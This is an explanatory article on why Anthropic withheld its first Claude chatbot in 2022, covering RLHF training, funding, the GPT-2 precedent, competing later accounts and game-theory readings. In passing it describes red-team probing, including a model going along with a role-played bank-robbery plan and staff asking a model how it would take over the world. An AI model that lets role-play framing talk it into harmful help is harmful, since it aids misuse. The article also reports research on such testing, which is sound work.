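# Anthropic's 2022 decision not to release its first Claude model before ChatGPT

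## Anthropic and chatbots in 2022

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, and Claude is the family of AI models that it sells. The company trained the first Claude, a chatbot, in 2022 but kept it in-house. On 30 November of that year, the rival company OpenAI launched a similar chatbot, ChatGPT, which became a huge commercial success. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said he held Claude back partly to avoid setting off a race between AI companies.

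### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, most of it from the internet. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. After billions of these adjustments, the network can produce grammatical prose, recall facts and write some computer code, although no programmer wrote those abilities in.

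This kind of training favours whatever a person would plausibly have written, whether or not it is true. Dario Amodei gave an example in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (March 2022). A model asked to name the mayor of Paris may well make up a French-sounding name if the answer was missing from its training text.

Larger networks, more text and more computing power all improve the predictions, by amounts that researchers can forecast. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several of its future founders worked out these "scaling laws" in 2019, while still at OpenAI, and then led the training of GPT-3, a model with about 175 billion parameters. Particular skills develop less smoothly. In the podcast, Amodei gave the example of adding two three-digit numbers, which a model with 5 billion parameters always got wrong and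 one with 100 billion got right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Developers therefore cannot be sure in advance what a model larger than any before it will be able to do.

A model fresh from this first stage makes a poor conversation partner. Given a question, it may carry on with more questions, since lists of questions are common online. Developers deal with this in a second stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually runs as follows:

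1. People write sample conversations, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model generates several answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer.
3. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a given answer.
4. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

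The resulting system answers questions, follows instructions and turns down some requests. Anthropic summarized the aim as "helpful, honest and harmless". The second stage needs far less computing power than the first, so in 2022 a company that already had a strong language model could turn it into a chatbot with fairly little further work.

Chatbots are hard to test because users can type anything. Hundreds of people might use a model for days before one of them asks about cricket, Amodei said in the podcast, and until then nobody knows how it will answer. A model that refuses to help with a bank robbery may also go along with a user who claims to be a video-game character planning one. Anthropic had both staff and outside contractors try to provoke bad answers, a practice known as red teaming. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and the company's president, noticed that Anthropic's scientists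 asked the model how it would take over the world, while the contractors asked how to poison a neighbour's dog.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president for research. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December 2020 and credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. It wrote that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". They founded Anthropic at the start of 2021. Its seven co-founders included Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, who runs policy, and Chris Olah, who leads research into the inner workings of neural networks.

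The founders explained in the podcast that they wanted to make a "focused research bet". They expected AI to keep improving as models grew, and they believed that useful safety research had to be done on large models. They had been pursuing this bet inside OpenAI and wanted an organisation that would base every strategic decision on it. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) gives a shorter explanation, that Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model.

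Other accounts put more weight on a falling-out. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, Perrigo cites a person who spoke with Amodei at the time and said Amodei distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Amodei declined to comment on whether he had distrusted people there. But in a later interview covered by The Decoder, a technology news site, he said that he had lost faith in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, and that although he led the GPT-3 project, the people at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and how to release models. Personal grievance may also have played a part. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, whose reporting The Decoder summarised in another article, Amodei repeatedly felt sidelined and tried to minimise Brockman's influence over the GPT models.

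Amodei made his remarks about sincerity years after the event, while running a competitor to OpenAI, so they deserve some caution. The preference for research over products is better supported, because OpenAI itself recorded it at the time.

The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit written into its charter. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) has published the wording of that public benefit. The 2021 charter committed Anthropic to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".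 In later versions, the phrase is "for the long term benefit of humanity".

When the podcast host asked what this meant in practice, Daniela Amodei gave a hypothetical example that resembled what happened a few months later. In it, Anthropic built a language model, judged it unsafe and wanted to do more research before releasing it. Shareholders of an ordinary company might complain that it was giving up money, but as she understood the law, shareholders of a public benefit corporation could not successfully sue over it. Her brother thought the legal form mattered more as a way of telling investors and employees what to expect. He was probably right, since directors of ordinary companies also have considerable freedom over when to launch a product. The form also permits restraint without requiring it, and Perrigo notes that it is unclear whether the public could sue Anthropic's directors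 for failing to put safety first.

### Anthropic's size and funding

Anthropic had around 40 employees in April 2022 and about 50 by the summer. It had nothing on sale. Daniela Amodei said that spring that the company was doing research and development and might offer products "down the road". Dario Amodei said the company needed models reasonably close to the state of the art for its safety research, but should not race ahead of other organisations or stir up excitement about giant models.

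This work was expensive even without products. Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. A second round, of $580 million, followed on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round.

Accounts of Bankman-Fried's investment mention both $500 million and $580 million. Anthropic announced $580 million as the size of the whole round, and according to Perrigo, Bankman-Fried put in $500 million of it through FTX. The other investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm. On these figures, Bankman-Fried supplied roughly 70 per cent of the $704 million Anthropic had raised in the two rounds.

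Several of Anthropic's early funders and employees, including Bankman-Fried, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative methods to work out how to do the most good. Its members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

Anthropic said in its April 2022 funding announcement that it had used reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful and harmless, and had released a dataset so that other laboratories could do something similar. An attentive reader could have worked out that the company was building an assistant, but it would have been much harder for outsiders to judge how good the assistant was.

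### What the public could already use

The public had already encountered chatbots and language models before 2022. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon afterwards began selling access to it as its first commercial product. Customers used the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to the model and receive the continuation. By early 2022 OpenAI had dropped the waiting list and made versions trained on human feedback the default. The main components of ChatGPT were therefore already on sale, though mostly to people who could write software or were willing to experiment on a page designed for developers.

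In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Journalists soon published its stranger answers, including rude remarks about Meta's chief executive. In September, Character.AI, a start-up founded by two former Google engineers, opened a service where anyone could chat with invented or imitated personalities.

Those two engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on LaMDA, Google's conversational model. Google had shown LaMDA publicly in May 2021 but had not opened it to general use. It became famous in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that it was sentient, which Google rejected. From August, the company let small numbers of people try LaMDA in a few tightly restricted demonstrations.

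Anthropic was therefore one of at least two companies with a capable conversational model that the public could not freely use. Several other organizations could also train large models. In the March podcast, Amodei listed GPT-3, LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher, mentioned others in China, South Korea and Israel, and remarked that "it seems like everyone has one nowadays". Discussions of Claude's release are clearer if they distinguish the *frontier* from the *public state of the art*. The frontier is the most capable models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. The public state of the art is the best model that outsiders can use or read about, and in 2022 it lagged behind the frontier by an amount that nobody outside the companies could measure.

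### The precedent of GPT-2

Anthropic's founders had been through an argument about withholding a model before. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish the full version. It cited the risk of malicious use, since spammers or propagandists might use the model to produce convincing text in bulk. OpenAI released a much smaller version at once and larger ones in stages, reaching 774 million parameters in August and the full model on 5 November. Dario Amodei co-wrote the research paper, and he, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the announcement.

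Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was no evidence GPT-2 could do the harm described, and called the policy the "opposite of open". *The Gradient*, an online AI magazine, ran an open letter asking OpenAI to publish the model. The letter compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which society had learned to live with because everybody knew what it could do. In August 2019, others released a free replication, which cost roughly $50,000 in cloud computing. When OpenAI published the full version in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

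Both sides could cite OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2. The delay did little visible damage and gave outsiders some months to study the smaller versions. It also showed that one company can keep a capability to itself only briefly once others know that it exists and roughly how to build it. The case is an imperfect guide to 2022 because OpenAI was worried about what users would do with GPT-2, whereas Amodei's stated worry about Claude included what competitors would do. OpenAI also advertised the model it was withholding, which was part of what annoyed its critics. Anthropic did not launch Claude in 2022, and few people outside the industry had heard of it.

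### Timeline

Sources differ slightly on when Claude was ready. Anthropic says it trained the first version in spring 2022, while Perrigo reports that the company was just finishing a new chatbot that summer. Both accounts may be right, since developers often keep training a model after its first version works.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2022 | Anthropic announces its $580 million funding round, led by Bankman-Fried |
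| Spring to summer 2022 | Anthropic trains the first Claude and decides against releasing it |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude, after months of tests with a few partner companies |

According to Singh's *Anthropic*, a November 2026 article in the Indian magazine *Open*, the partners in those tests included the search engine company DuckDuckGo, the question-and-answer site Quora, and Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents.

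## What is documented about the decision

No memo, board minute or internal message from 2022 about holding Claude back is public. The only public evidence from that year is a handful of research papers in which Anthropic described its chatbots without mentioning a launch. The rest comes from explanations the company and its staff have given since March 2023. Everyone who has given one agrees that Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and did not put it on the market. They differ on when it was ready, why Anthropic kept it back, and what made a release acceptable a few months later.

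### What Anthropic had built

The best guide to the technology is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, a paper by Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues that Anthropic posted in April 2022. The team used RLHF to train language models of up to 52 billion parameters, less than a third the size of GPT-3. Paid workers typed requests of their choice into a chat window and picked the more helpful of two answers. In separate conversations, they tried to draw out harmful answers and marked the worse of the two. About once a week, the team retrained the model on the new choices and gave the workers the updated version.

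Anthropic therefore had a chatbot in regular use by the spring, although its users were paid workers. When the team compared the model's answers with answers from hired writers, the workers preferred the model's somewhat more than half the time.

Anthropic disclosed much of this research. Bai and colleagues released the workers' choices as a dataset. They also printed their model's answers to questions that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had used to demonstrate their own systems, which let rivals compare the results directly. OpenAI had described a similar training method a month earlier, so it probably learned little from Anthropic's. Outsiders did not have the model itself, and they did not know its name because the paper never mentions Claude.

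Publishing the method while withholding the model follows a policy that Anthropic set out in its 2023 essay on AI safety. The company mostly does not publish research that improves models' general capabilities, because it does not want to speed up progress. It does publish methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless, even when those methods have commercial value. Anthropic acknowledged in the essay that people in the field dispute whether RLHF was "really" safety research, but argued that it was, because later safety methods depend on it.

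Two more papers support the company's statement that it was using its chatbots for research. In August 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt, Kernion and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, along with a record of nearly 39,000 attempts by workers to provoke bad answers. They found that among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to provoke, which nobody could have learned from small models alone.

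*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues, followed on 15 December. In this method, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then judges which of two answers better fits the principles, and these judgements replace human judgements about harm in training the reward model. Anthropic has said that the technique works only on large models. The paper came out two weeks after ChatGPT, so the team must have done most of the work before ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence that the research was real, but weaker evidence that research was the reason for holding the model back, because a company can study a model and sell it at the same time.

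None of these papers establishes how strong Claude was, but outside researchers did test a closely related model. In November 2022, Liang, Bommasani, Lee and colleagues at Stanford University published *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which compared 30 models, including a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic gave them access to. Anthropic's model was in the top three for accuracy on their main tests, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model derived from GPT-3 that any customer could already buy, ranked first.

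The Stanford tests covered tasks such as answering set questions and summarising documents, so a model could come third and still be much better at conversation. Anthropic may also have lent an older model than the one its staff called Claude. Even so, the result does not suggest that Anthropic was far ahead of everything on sale. If it had a large lead in 2022, that lead was probably in conversation.

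### The explanations since 2023

Anthropic gave the earliest of these explanations on 8 March 2023, six days before it opened Claude to customers. The decision takes up two sentences of a long essay. The company wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It had since begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller. In the preceding sentence, the company said it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it does not publish how it achieved them. Anthropic did not mention OpenAI or a race in that passage, but it warned elsewhere in the essay that fast progress might set off competitive races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems.

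Fourteen months later, the TIME profile expanded the two sentences into a story centered on Amodei. By Perrigo's account, Anthropic had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and the team was in awe of it. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but he had the company continue internal safety testing instead, to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

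Amodei also compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Amodei argued that the market rewards AI companies for taking risks and punishes those that hold back. He wanted to change the incentives so that no company would face that choice.

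Tom Brown, another co-founder, added a more practical consideration in a 2025 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. A summary of the interview by Summify, a service that condenses videos automatically, gives two reasons for holding back a version of Claude that ran inside Slack, the workplace messaging program, in mid-2022. Anthropic was unsure how a launch would affect society, and its serving infrastructure, the hardware and software that let many people use a model at once, was underdeveloped. A public chatbot needs far more of this infrastructure than a bot for fifty colleagues.

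According to InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, another summary of the interview, the company hesitated to launch products until ChatGPT's success showed the potential. Glasp, which reproduces part of the transcript, quotes Brown as saying that the founders initially "didn't know if we were necessarily going to make a product". These condensed versions may not preserve how much weight Brown gave each reason, but as a co-founder he had little to gain by inventing a shortage of servers.

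Amodei explained the decision in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race and not give us enough time" to build the systems safely. After another company released its model, Anthropic's attitude became "Okay, the arms race has kicked off", so it could release its own. He thought that the delay had probably given the world a few more months and that it had lost Anthropic its lead among consumers.

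He also called the situation a "one-time overhang". An overhang is a gap between what developers can already build and what they have released, which a single launch can close. NDTV took the phrase to mean that Anthropic had a temporary edge. But Amodei went on to say that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models" too, which suggests he meant that the industry knew more than the public did, rather than that only Anthropic had a chatbot worth releasing.

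The most recent account, Singh's from November 2026, describes a Slack discussion in which some employees wanted to wait. They feared that a successful Claude would push other laboratories to hurry, and that nobody would spend much time testing the second or third model once the first was out. Amodei shared enough of that fear to hold the model back. Earlier accounts do not mention this debate, which makes the decision look less like one person's than it does in TIME. Singh does not say who told him about the discussion.

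The subheading of Singh's article includes a further claim, that the founders have told investors of "one decision they're prepared to make all over again". It does not name the decision, but readers will naturally think of 2022 because the headline is about the company "that let ChatGPT go first". If the founders had put this in the S-1 share prospectus of 26 October 2026, it would carry some weight, because American law makes a company liable to investors for false statements in such a filing. The cover pages that Anthropic filed deal with share classes, voting control and the company's public benefit purpose, and contain nothing about 2022.

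Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went through the filing closely and listed ten main points, none of which is the 2022 decision. His first point is that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety", so it would be odd for the filing to promote a past sacrifice for safety. Without the founders' own wording, the claim is best credited to the magazine alone.

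### Where they differ

| Account | When Claude was ready | Reason for holding back | What allowed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Spring 2022 | Safety research; care about demonstrating frontier capabilities | The gap to the public state of the art had narrowed |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Summer 2022 | Fear of triggering a race; more safety testing | Not stated |
| Brown, 2025, as summarised by Summify and InfoCaptor | Mid-2022 | Uncertain effect on society; weak serving infrastructure | ChatGPT's success showed the potential |
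| Amodei, February 2026, as reported by NDTV | In 2022, before ChatGPT | Fear of an arms race; too little time to build safely | The arms race had begun |
| Singh, November 2026 | Summer 2022 | Fear that rivals would hurry and test less | ChatGPT was out, so secrecy could do little |

The difference over dates is the easiest to resolve, because all the dates are consistent with a model that Anthropic kept improving after the spring. The April paper confirms that Anthropic had a conversational model by then. Brown's Slack version dates from the middle of the year, and Perrigo places the decision "some three months" before ChatGPT, which means late August or early September. The starting date still matters for measuring the company's restraint. Anthropic held the model back for six months or more before ChatGPT appeared if the count starts in the spring, but only about three if it starts with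 the decision reported in TIME.

The wording from 2023 connects the two motives, safety research and fear of a race. If the method stays secret, there is little point in being careful about demonstrating a capability unless the demonstration alone would change what others do. Rivals would learn that the capability was possible, and their managers and investors would begin to ask for it. Amodei described the same process in 2026 and called it an arms race.

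Amodei had expressed concern about competition before ChatGPT came out. In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez, Lovitt, Amodei and others at Anthropic published *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that the prospect of profit and prestige pushes developers to deploy models before anyone understands what the models can do. A month later, Amodei said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that Anthropic should avoid stirring up excitement about giant models. These statements predate the decision, and they are the best reason to believe that concern about competition played a part in it.

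In 2023 the stated purpose was research, but by 2026 Amodei was emphasizing the race. This shift may have an innocent explanation. Nobody could be sure in March 2023 how large the race would become, and a company about to launch a product may not have wanted to accuse a competitor of starting one. Preventing a race for a few months also makes a better story than being busy with experiments. The account has probably become neater in hindsight, without anyone having made it up.

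Safety testing is harder to reconcile with the other explanations. Researchers can use one model to study methods that will apply to later ones, as Anthropic did with its red-teaming and constitutional work. Testing for public release is different because it is meant to decide whether a particular model is fit. Perrigo reports that Anthropic chose to continue testing, but neither Anthropic in 2023 nor Amodei in 2026 said that passing a test had allowed release. Both pointed to what other companies had done. The infrastructure shortage Brown described, if the summary is right, is unrelated to races or research. It would have made a large public launch difficult even for a company that wanted one.

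The 2023 essay says release became acceptable because the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed, while Amodei said in 2026 that it was because a race was already under way. ChatGPT brought about both conditions on the same day, so Anthropic did not have to choose between them in practice, but they could lead to different decisions in future. If a rival had launched a chatbot much weaker than Claude and other companies had rushed to copy it, Anthropic could have released Claude at once under Amodei's 2026 reasoning, because the race was on. It would have had to wait under the 2023 reasoning, because Claude would still have been far ahead of anything the public could use.

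The 2023 condition is stricter for a company with a strong model, but Anthropic used it to describe what it had done with Claude and did not promise to apply it again. The gap closed on 14 March 2023, the day Anthropic announced Claude, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model.

The accounts give consistent reasons for the decision. Most of what Anthropic and Amodei have said can be read as a single view, that a striking public demonstration would speed up competitors and that the time was better spent on research. The accounts differ on the condition for release, and the looser condition came later.

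### Early access before March 2023

Anthropic gave partner companies access to Claude before its public release in March. Quora included Claude in Poe, an app that offers several chatbots, and opened Poe to iPhone users in February 2023, so members of the public could chat with Claude about five weeks before Anthropic announced it. DuckDuckGo used Claude and a model from OpenAI in a feature that answered questions by summarising Wikipedia.

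The March release was fairly narrow. Anthropic invited businesses to request access to the full Claude and a faster, cheaper version called Claude Instant. It opened its own chat website to the public in July, at first only in the United States and Britain.

The partner tests also let outsiders judge the model. In January 2023, Riley Goodside and Spencer Papay of the data company Scale AI published a comparison of Claude with ChatGPT. They found that Claude was a serious competitor that was better at refusing inappropriate requests and wrote more naturally, but was worse at programming. This fits the Stanford result from November quite well. However, Anthropic had had several more months to improve the model by then, so the comparison cannot show what Claude was like in the summer.

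The start date of early access is unclear. Singh says only that partners had been testing for months by March, and he presents the tests as a response to ChatGPT. In his account, secrecy could do little to slow OpenAI down once it had launched ChatGPT, and Anthropic could at least learn from watching people use its own model.

A former employee's recollections suggest that Anthropic's commercial plans predated ChatGPT. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023, when Vendrov held a junior post at the company. He had expected to help shape its strategy for beneficial deployment, but by November he had found that the decisions were mostly made and that Anthropic was pursuing "boring use cases like automating customer support". The revenue would help it raise more money for bigger models and more research.

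Vendrov warns that he wrote little down at the time and is giving the gist of conversations from memory. An error of a few weeks would matter, because ChatGPT came out on November 30. If he has the month right, Anthropic was already planning to earn money from its models before OpenAI made chatbots famous. The later explanations could still be true, because Anthropic could have quietly sold a customer-service tool to businesses while avoiding a free chatbot, which would have shown rivals much more. But the timing would mean that the company had put off a public launch while still intending to sell its models.

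### What remains unknown

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic or from people who have worked there. Perrigo's profile is the most independent of the main accounts. He based it on three days at the company's headquarters and interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees, and he disclosed that Salesforce, whose chief executive owns TIME, has invested in Anthropic. On the podcast in 2026, Amodei called the decision "public" and "well documented", NDTV reported. It is well documented in that Anthropic has described it several times. The research papers show that the chatbot existed, and nobody outside the company has published evidence against the basic story, but no outsider can confirm the motive.

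It is not certain who made the decision. Perrigo and Singh both attribute it to Amodei, while the company's essay and Amodei himself use "we". Singh's account suggests that staff influenced Amodei. It is also unclear whether the other founders had to agree, whether the board voted, and whether Bankman-Fried or any other investor knew about the choice.

Singh reports that employees argued about the release on Slack, so a written record may well exist. Any such messages would show which reasons employees gave before anyone knew how ChatGPT would turn out, and whether they mentioned the shortage of infrastructure. Anthropic has not published them.

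The quality of the model in summer 2022 is also uncertain. Perrigo reports that the staff were impressed with it, but they had built it. The outside tests were run on either a model that may not have been Claude or a 2023 version.

The largest gap in the accounts is how far Anthropic's release plans had progressed. None gives a proposed launch date, price or product design from the summer of 2022. Anthropic may have called off a release that was ready, or it may have discussed the idea and continued its research. Amodei's statement that "we chose not to release this" is consistent with either.

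## Three readings of the decision

The same few facts support different opinions of Anthropic. Supporters regard the 2022 decision as a sacrifice for safety. Sceptics reply that a small research company had ordinary reasons to wait. Some former allies accept that the founders meant well, but think the company has since given up the attitude behind the decision.

### A real sacrifice

Supporters accept Amodei's account of his motives and believe he understood what Anthropic was giving up. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

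An example with invented numbers makes his comparison with the prisoner's dilemma easier to judge. Suppose that companies A and B each have a working chatbot and must decide whether to release it. A company that launches alone gets 6 units of profit, and two that launch together get 3 each. Any launch also starts a race in which everyone spends more and tests less, which costs each company 4 units, even one that held back. If neither launches, both get 0. Any other payoffs ranked in the same order would lead to the same choices.

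| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B 2 |
| **A releases** | A 2, B −4 | A −1, B −1 |

If B holds back, A scores 2 by releasing and 0 by waiting. If B releases, A scores −1 by releasing and −4 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both release and score −1, although each would have scored 0 if both had waited. A company that holds back alone does worst, because the race starts anyway and its rival takes the market.

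Holding back alone has some value because real companies do not have to choose at the same moment. If A is ready first and waits, the race begins only when B launches, which gives everyone the months in between. Amodei claims roughly this for the 2022 decision. The more companies there are, the less time one of them can expect to gain by waiting. If five others could launch, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding back for the next few months, the chance that all five hold back is about 33 per cent.

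A company that cared only about its own profits would still have released first. But suppose A also counts 3 units of harm to the public whenever a race starts. Releasing first then gives A −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both companies wait. If B has already released, A gets −4 by releasing too and −7 by waiting. Such a company waits as long as its rivals do and releases once one of them does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it fits Anthropic's conduct better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which no player has a reason to wait.

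Amodei's remark that the decision was "not totally clear-cut" makes sense even if he was sincere. Perrigo points out that a race began anyway, and that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had worried about for years. In July 2023, Amodei warned US senators that AI might soon be able to cause large-scale destruction. An earlier launch might have drawn regulators' attention sooner. Perrigo also describes critics who object that building frontier models adds to competitive pressure, however careful the builder is, and Anthropic kept building models after it held back the 2022 release.

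### When restraint is a costly signal

Outsiders cannot observe how much a company cares about public harm, so they have to infer it from what the company does. An act is a *costly signal* of commitment if someone without that commitment would not accept the loss it involves. Fewer companies would give up a market than publish an essay about safety, which any company can do.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to Claude in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The authors describe four ways in which a signal can be costly:

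- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at the outset, for example by building a testing facility.
- **Instalment costs:** the sender commits itself to paying later, for example through continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays now but may earn the money back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

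*Decoding Intentions* classes the delay of Claude as an instalment cost, because Anthropic accepted a possible loss of future revenue. It argues that Anthropic, by waiting until another company had released a similar product, showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no commercial reason to flatter Anthropic.

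The signal also reached people who worry about AI risk. Altman had given warnings much like Amodei's, but Perrigo found that many in the AI safety community thought Amodei more credible because his company had withheld Claude.

The decision is evidence that Anthropic was committed to safety only to the extent that an uncommitted company would have been less likely to hold the model back. An observer might begin 50 per cent confident that Anthropic was committed, and think that a committed company had a 90 per cent chance of holding back. If the observer thinks an uncommitted company had only a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the decision should raise their confidence to 90 per cent. But if they think an uncommitted company had an 80 per cent chance of waiting for its own reasons, their confidence should rise only to 53 per cent.

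Researchers also ask how easily a company could fake a signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) defines "fakeability" as how hard it is to send a signal without performing the act that goes with it. Anthropic did perform the act, since it had a chatbot and didn't release it. The reason for waiting is much easier to fake. A company that waited because of its servers could later say it had waited out of caution.

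The signal also reached hardly anyone in 2022. Anthropic's employees knew that it was withholding a chatbot, but the company had not told the public, so the decision could not assure OpenAI or Google that Anthropic would wait if they did. Anthropic explained the decision only after the race had started.

### Ordinary reasons to wait

Sceptics argue that a company with no special concern for safety might have done the same thing, which could be true even if Amodei is not lying. In the two-company example, suppose A has too few servers to supply the whole market and could earn only 3 by launching alone. The race would reduce its score to −1, so A would do better to wait, even if it cared nothing for the public. Once B had launched, A would do better to follow. An outsider could not tell this company from the public-spirited one.

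Anthropic may have had several such motives, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Possible motive | What supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Too few servers for a public launch | Tom Brown mentioned it in 2025, according to a summary of his interview | Some evidence, second-hand |
| No settled plan to sell a product | Daniela Amodei spoke in spring 2022 of possible products later; Brown said the founders had not been sure they would make one | Good evidence, partly from the time |
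| Doubt that a chatbot would succeed | Another summary of Brown's interview says ChatGPT showed the potential | Some evidence, second-hand |
| No urgent need for revenue | Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022 | The money is certain, the motive is conjecture |
| Fear of embarrassing answers | Journalists mocked Meta's BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 | Conjecture |
| A reputation for caution, to help with hiring and funding | Anthropic benefited from one later | Conjecture about 2022 |

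Any doubt Anthropic had about the product matters most to the reading of the decision as a sacrifice, because people cannot knowingly give up a fortune they do not expect. Perrigo's report that Amodei foresaw fame and fortune dates from 2024, when it was widely known what ChatGPT had done for OpenAI.

The shortage of servers is a good reason for not opening a free website to millions of people that summer, but it only weakly explains why Anthropic offered no product at all. The company could have limited the number of users with a waiting list, or spent some of its new funding on computing power if a launch had been the priority.

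Sceptics' claim that a reputation for caution is valuable is better supported. Perrigo reports that Anthropic's executives thought their reputation for safety would help keep the company independent, as would talented staff and proprietary algorithms. Jack Clark told him that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". If Clark is right, caution can be profitable, and a company that profits from caution has not shown that it would still be cautious if doing so lost money.

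Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks the reputation was never deserved. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". She argues that the company has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm chatbots already do, including everyday errors. Her complaint is about Anthropic's safety policies, but it also applies to the 2022 decision, because fear of a race is mostly fear of later, more powerful systems.

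Anthropic is less likely to have held Claude back to gain this reputation. A company that wanted credit for caution would have announced that it was withholding a model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a sceptical blog post, compares that episode with Anthropic's 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model the company initially kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The post credits Clark with making the public case for withholding GPT-2 when he was OpenAI's policy director. He therefore knew how much attention such an announcement could attract, yet Anthropic made none in 2022.

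The sceptics' argument shows that the decision is weak evidence of Anthropic's values, but the stated motive may have been true, since a company can worry about a race and also be short of servers. Amodei's early 2022 warnings about competition still count in his favour.

### Sincere at first, but changed since

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and resigned in late summer 2026. That November he published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which defends the founders' motives and criticises what followed. He writes that the founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if advanced AI came from people who understood its risks and would "take costly action to avoid them". He is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

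Zarkesh thinks this belief gradually led the company astray. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and staff can then justify weakening a safety principle to keep that lead. He became disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

The two-company example shows how this can happen without anyone becoming less well-meaning. Suppose the version of A that counts harm to the public must choose before it knows what B will do. With the numbers above, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. If A comes to believe that B would be a dangerous leader, and counts 4 more units of harm if B gets ahead alone, it must be almost 88 per cent sure that B will hold back. A cares about the public as much as before, but it is less willing to wait because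 it trusts B less.

By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic's strategy moved in the direction this would predict. At first the company was unsure whether to do research that made models more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it decided it was desirable to push towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also says competitive pressure led Anthropic to drop its *unilateral pause commitment*, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fell short, regardless of what competitors did.

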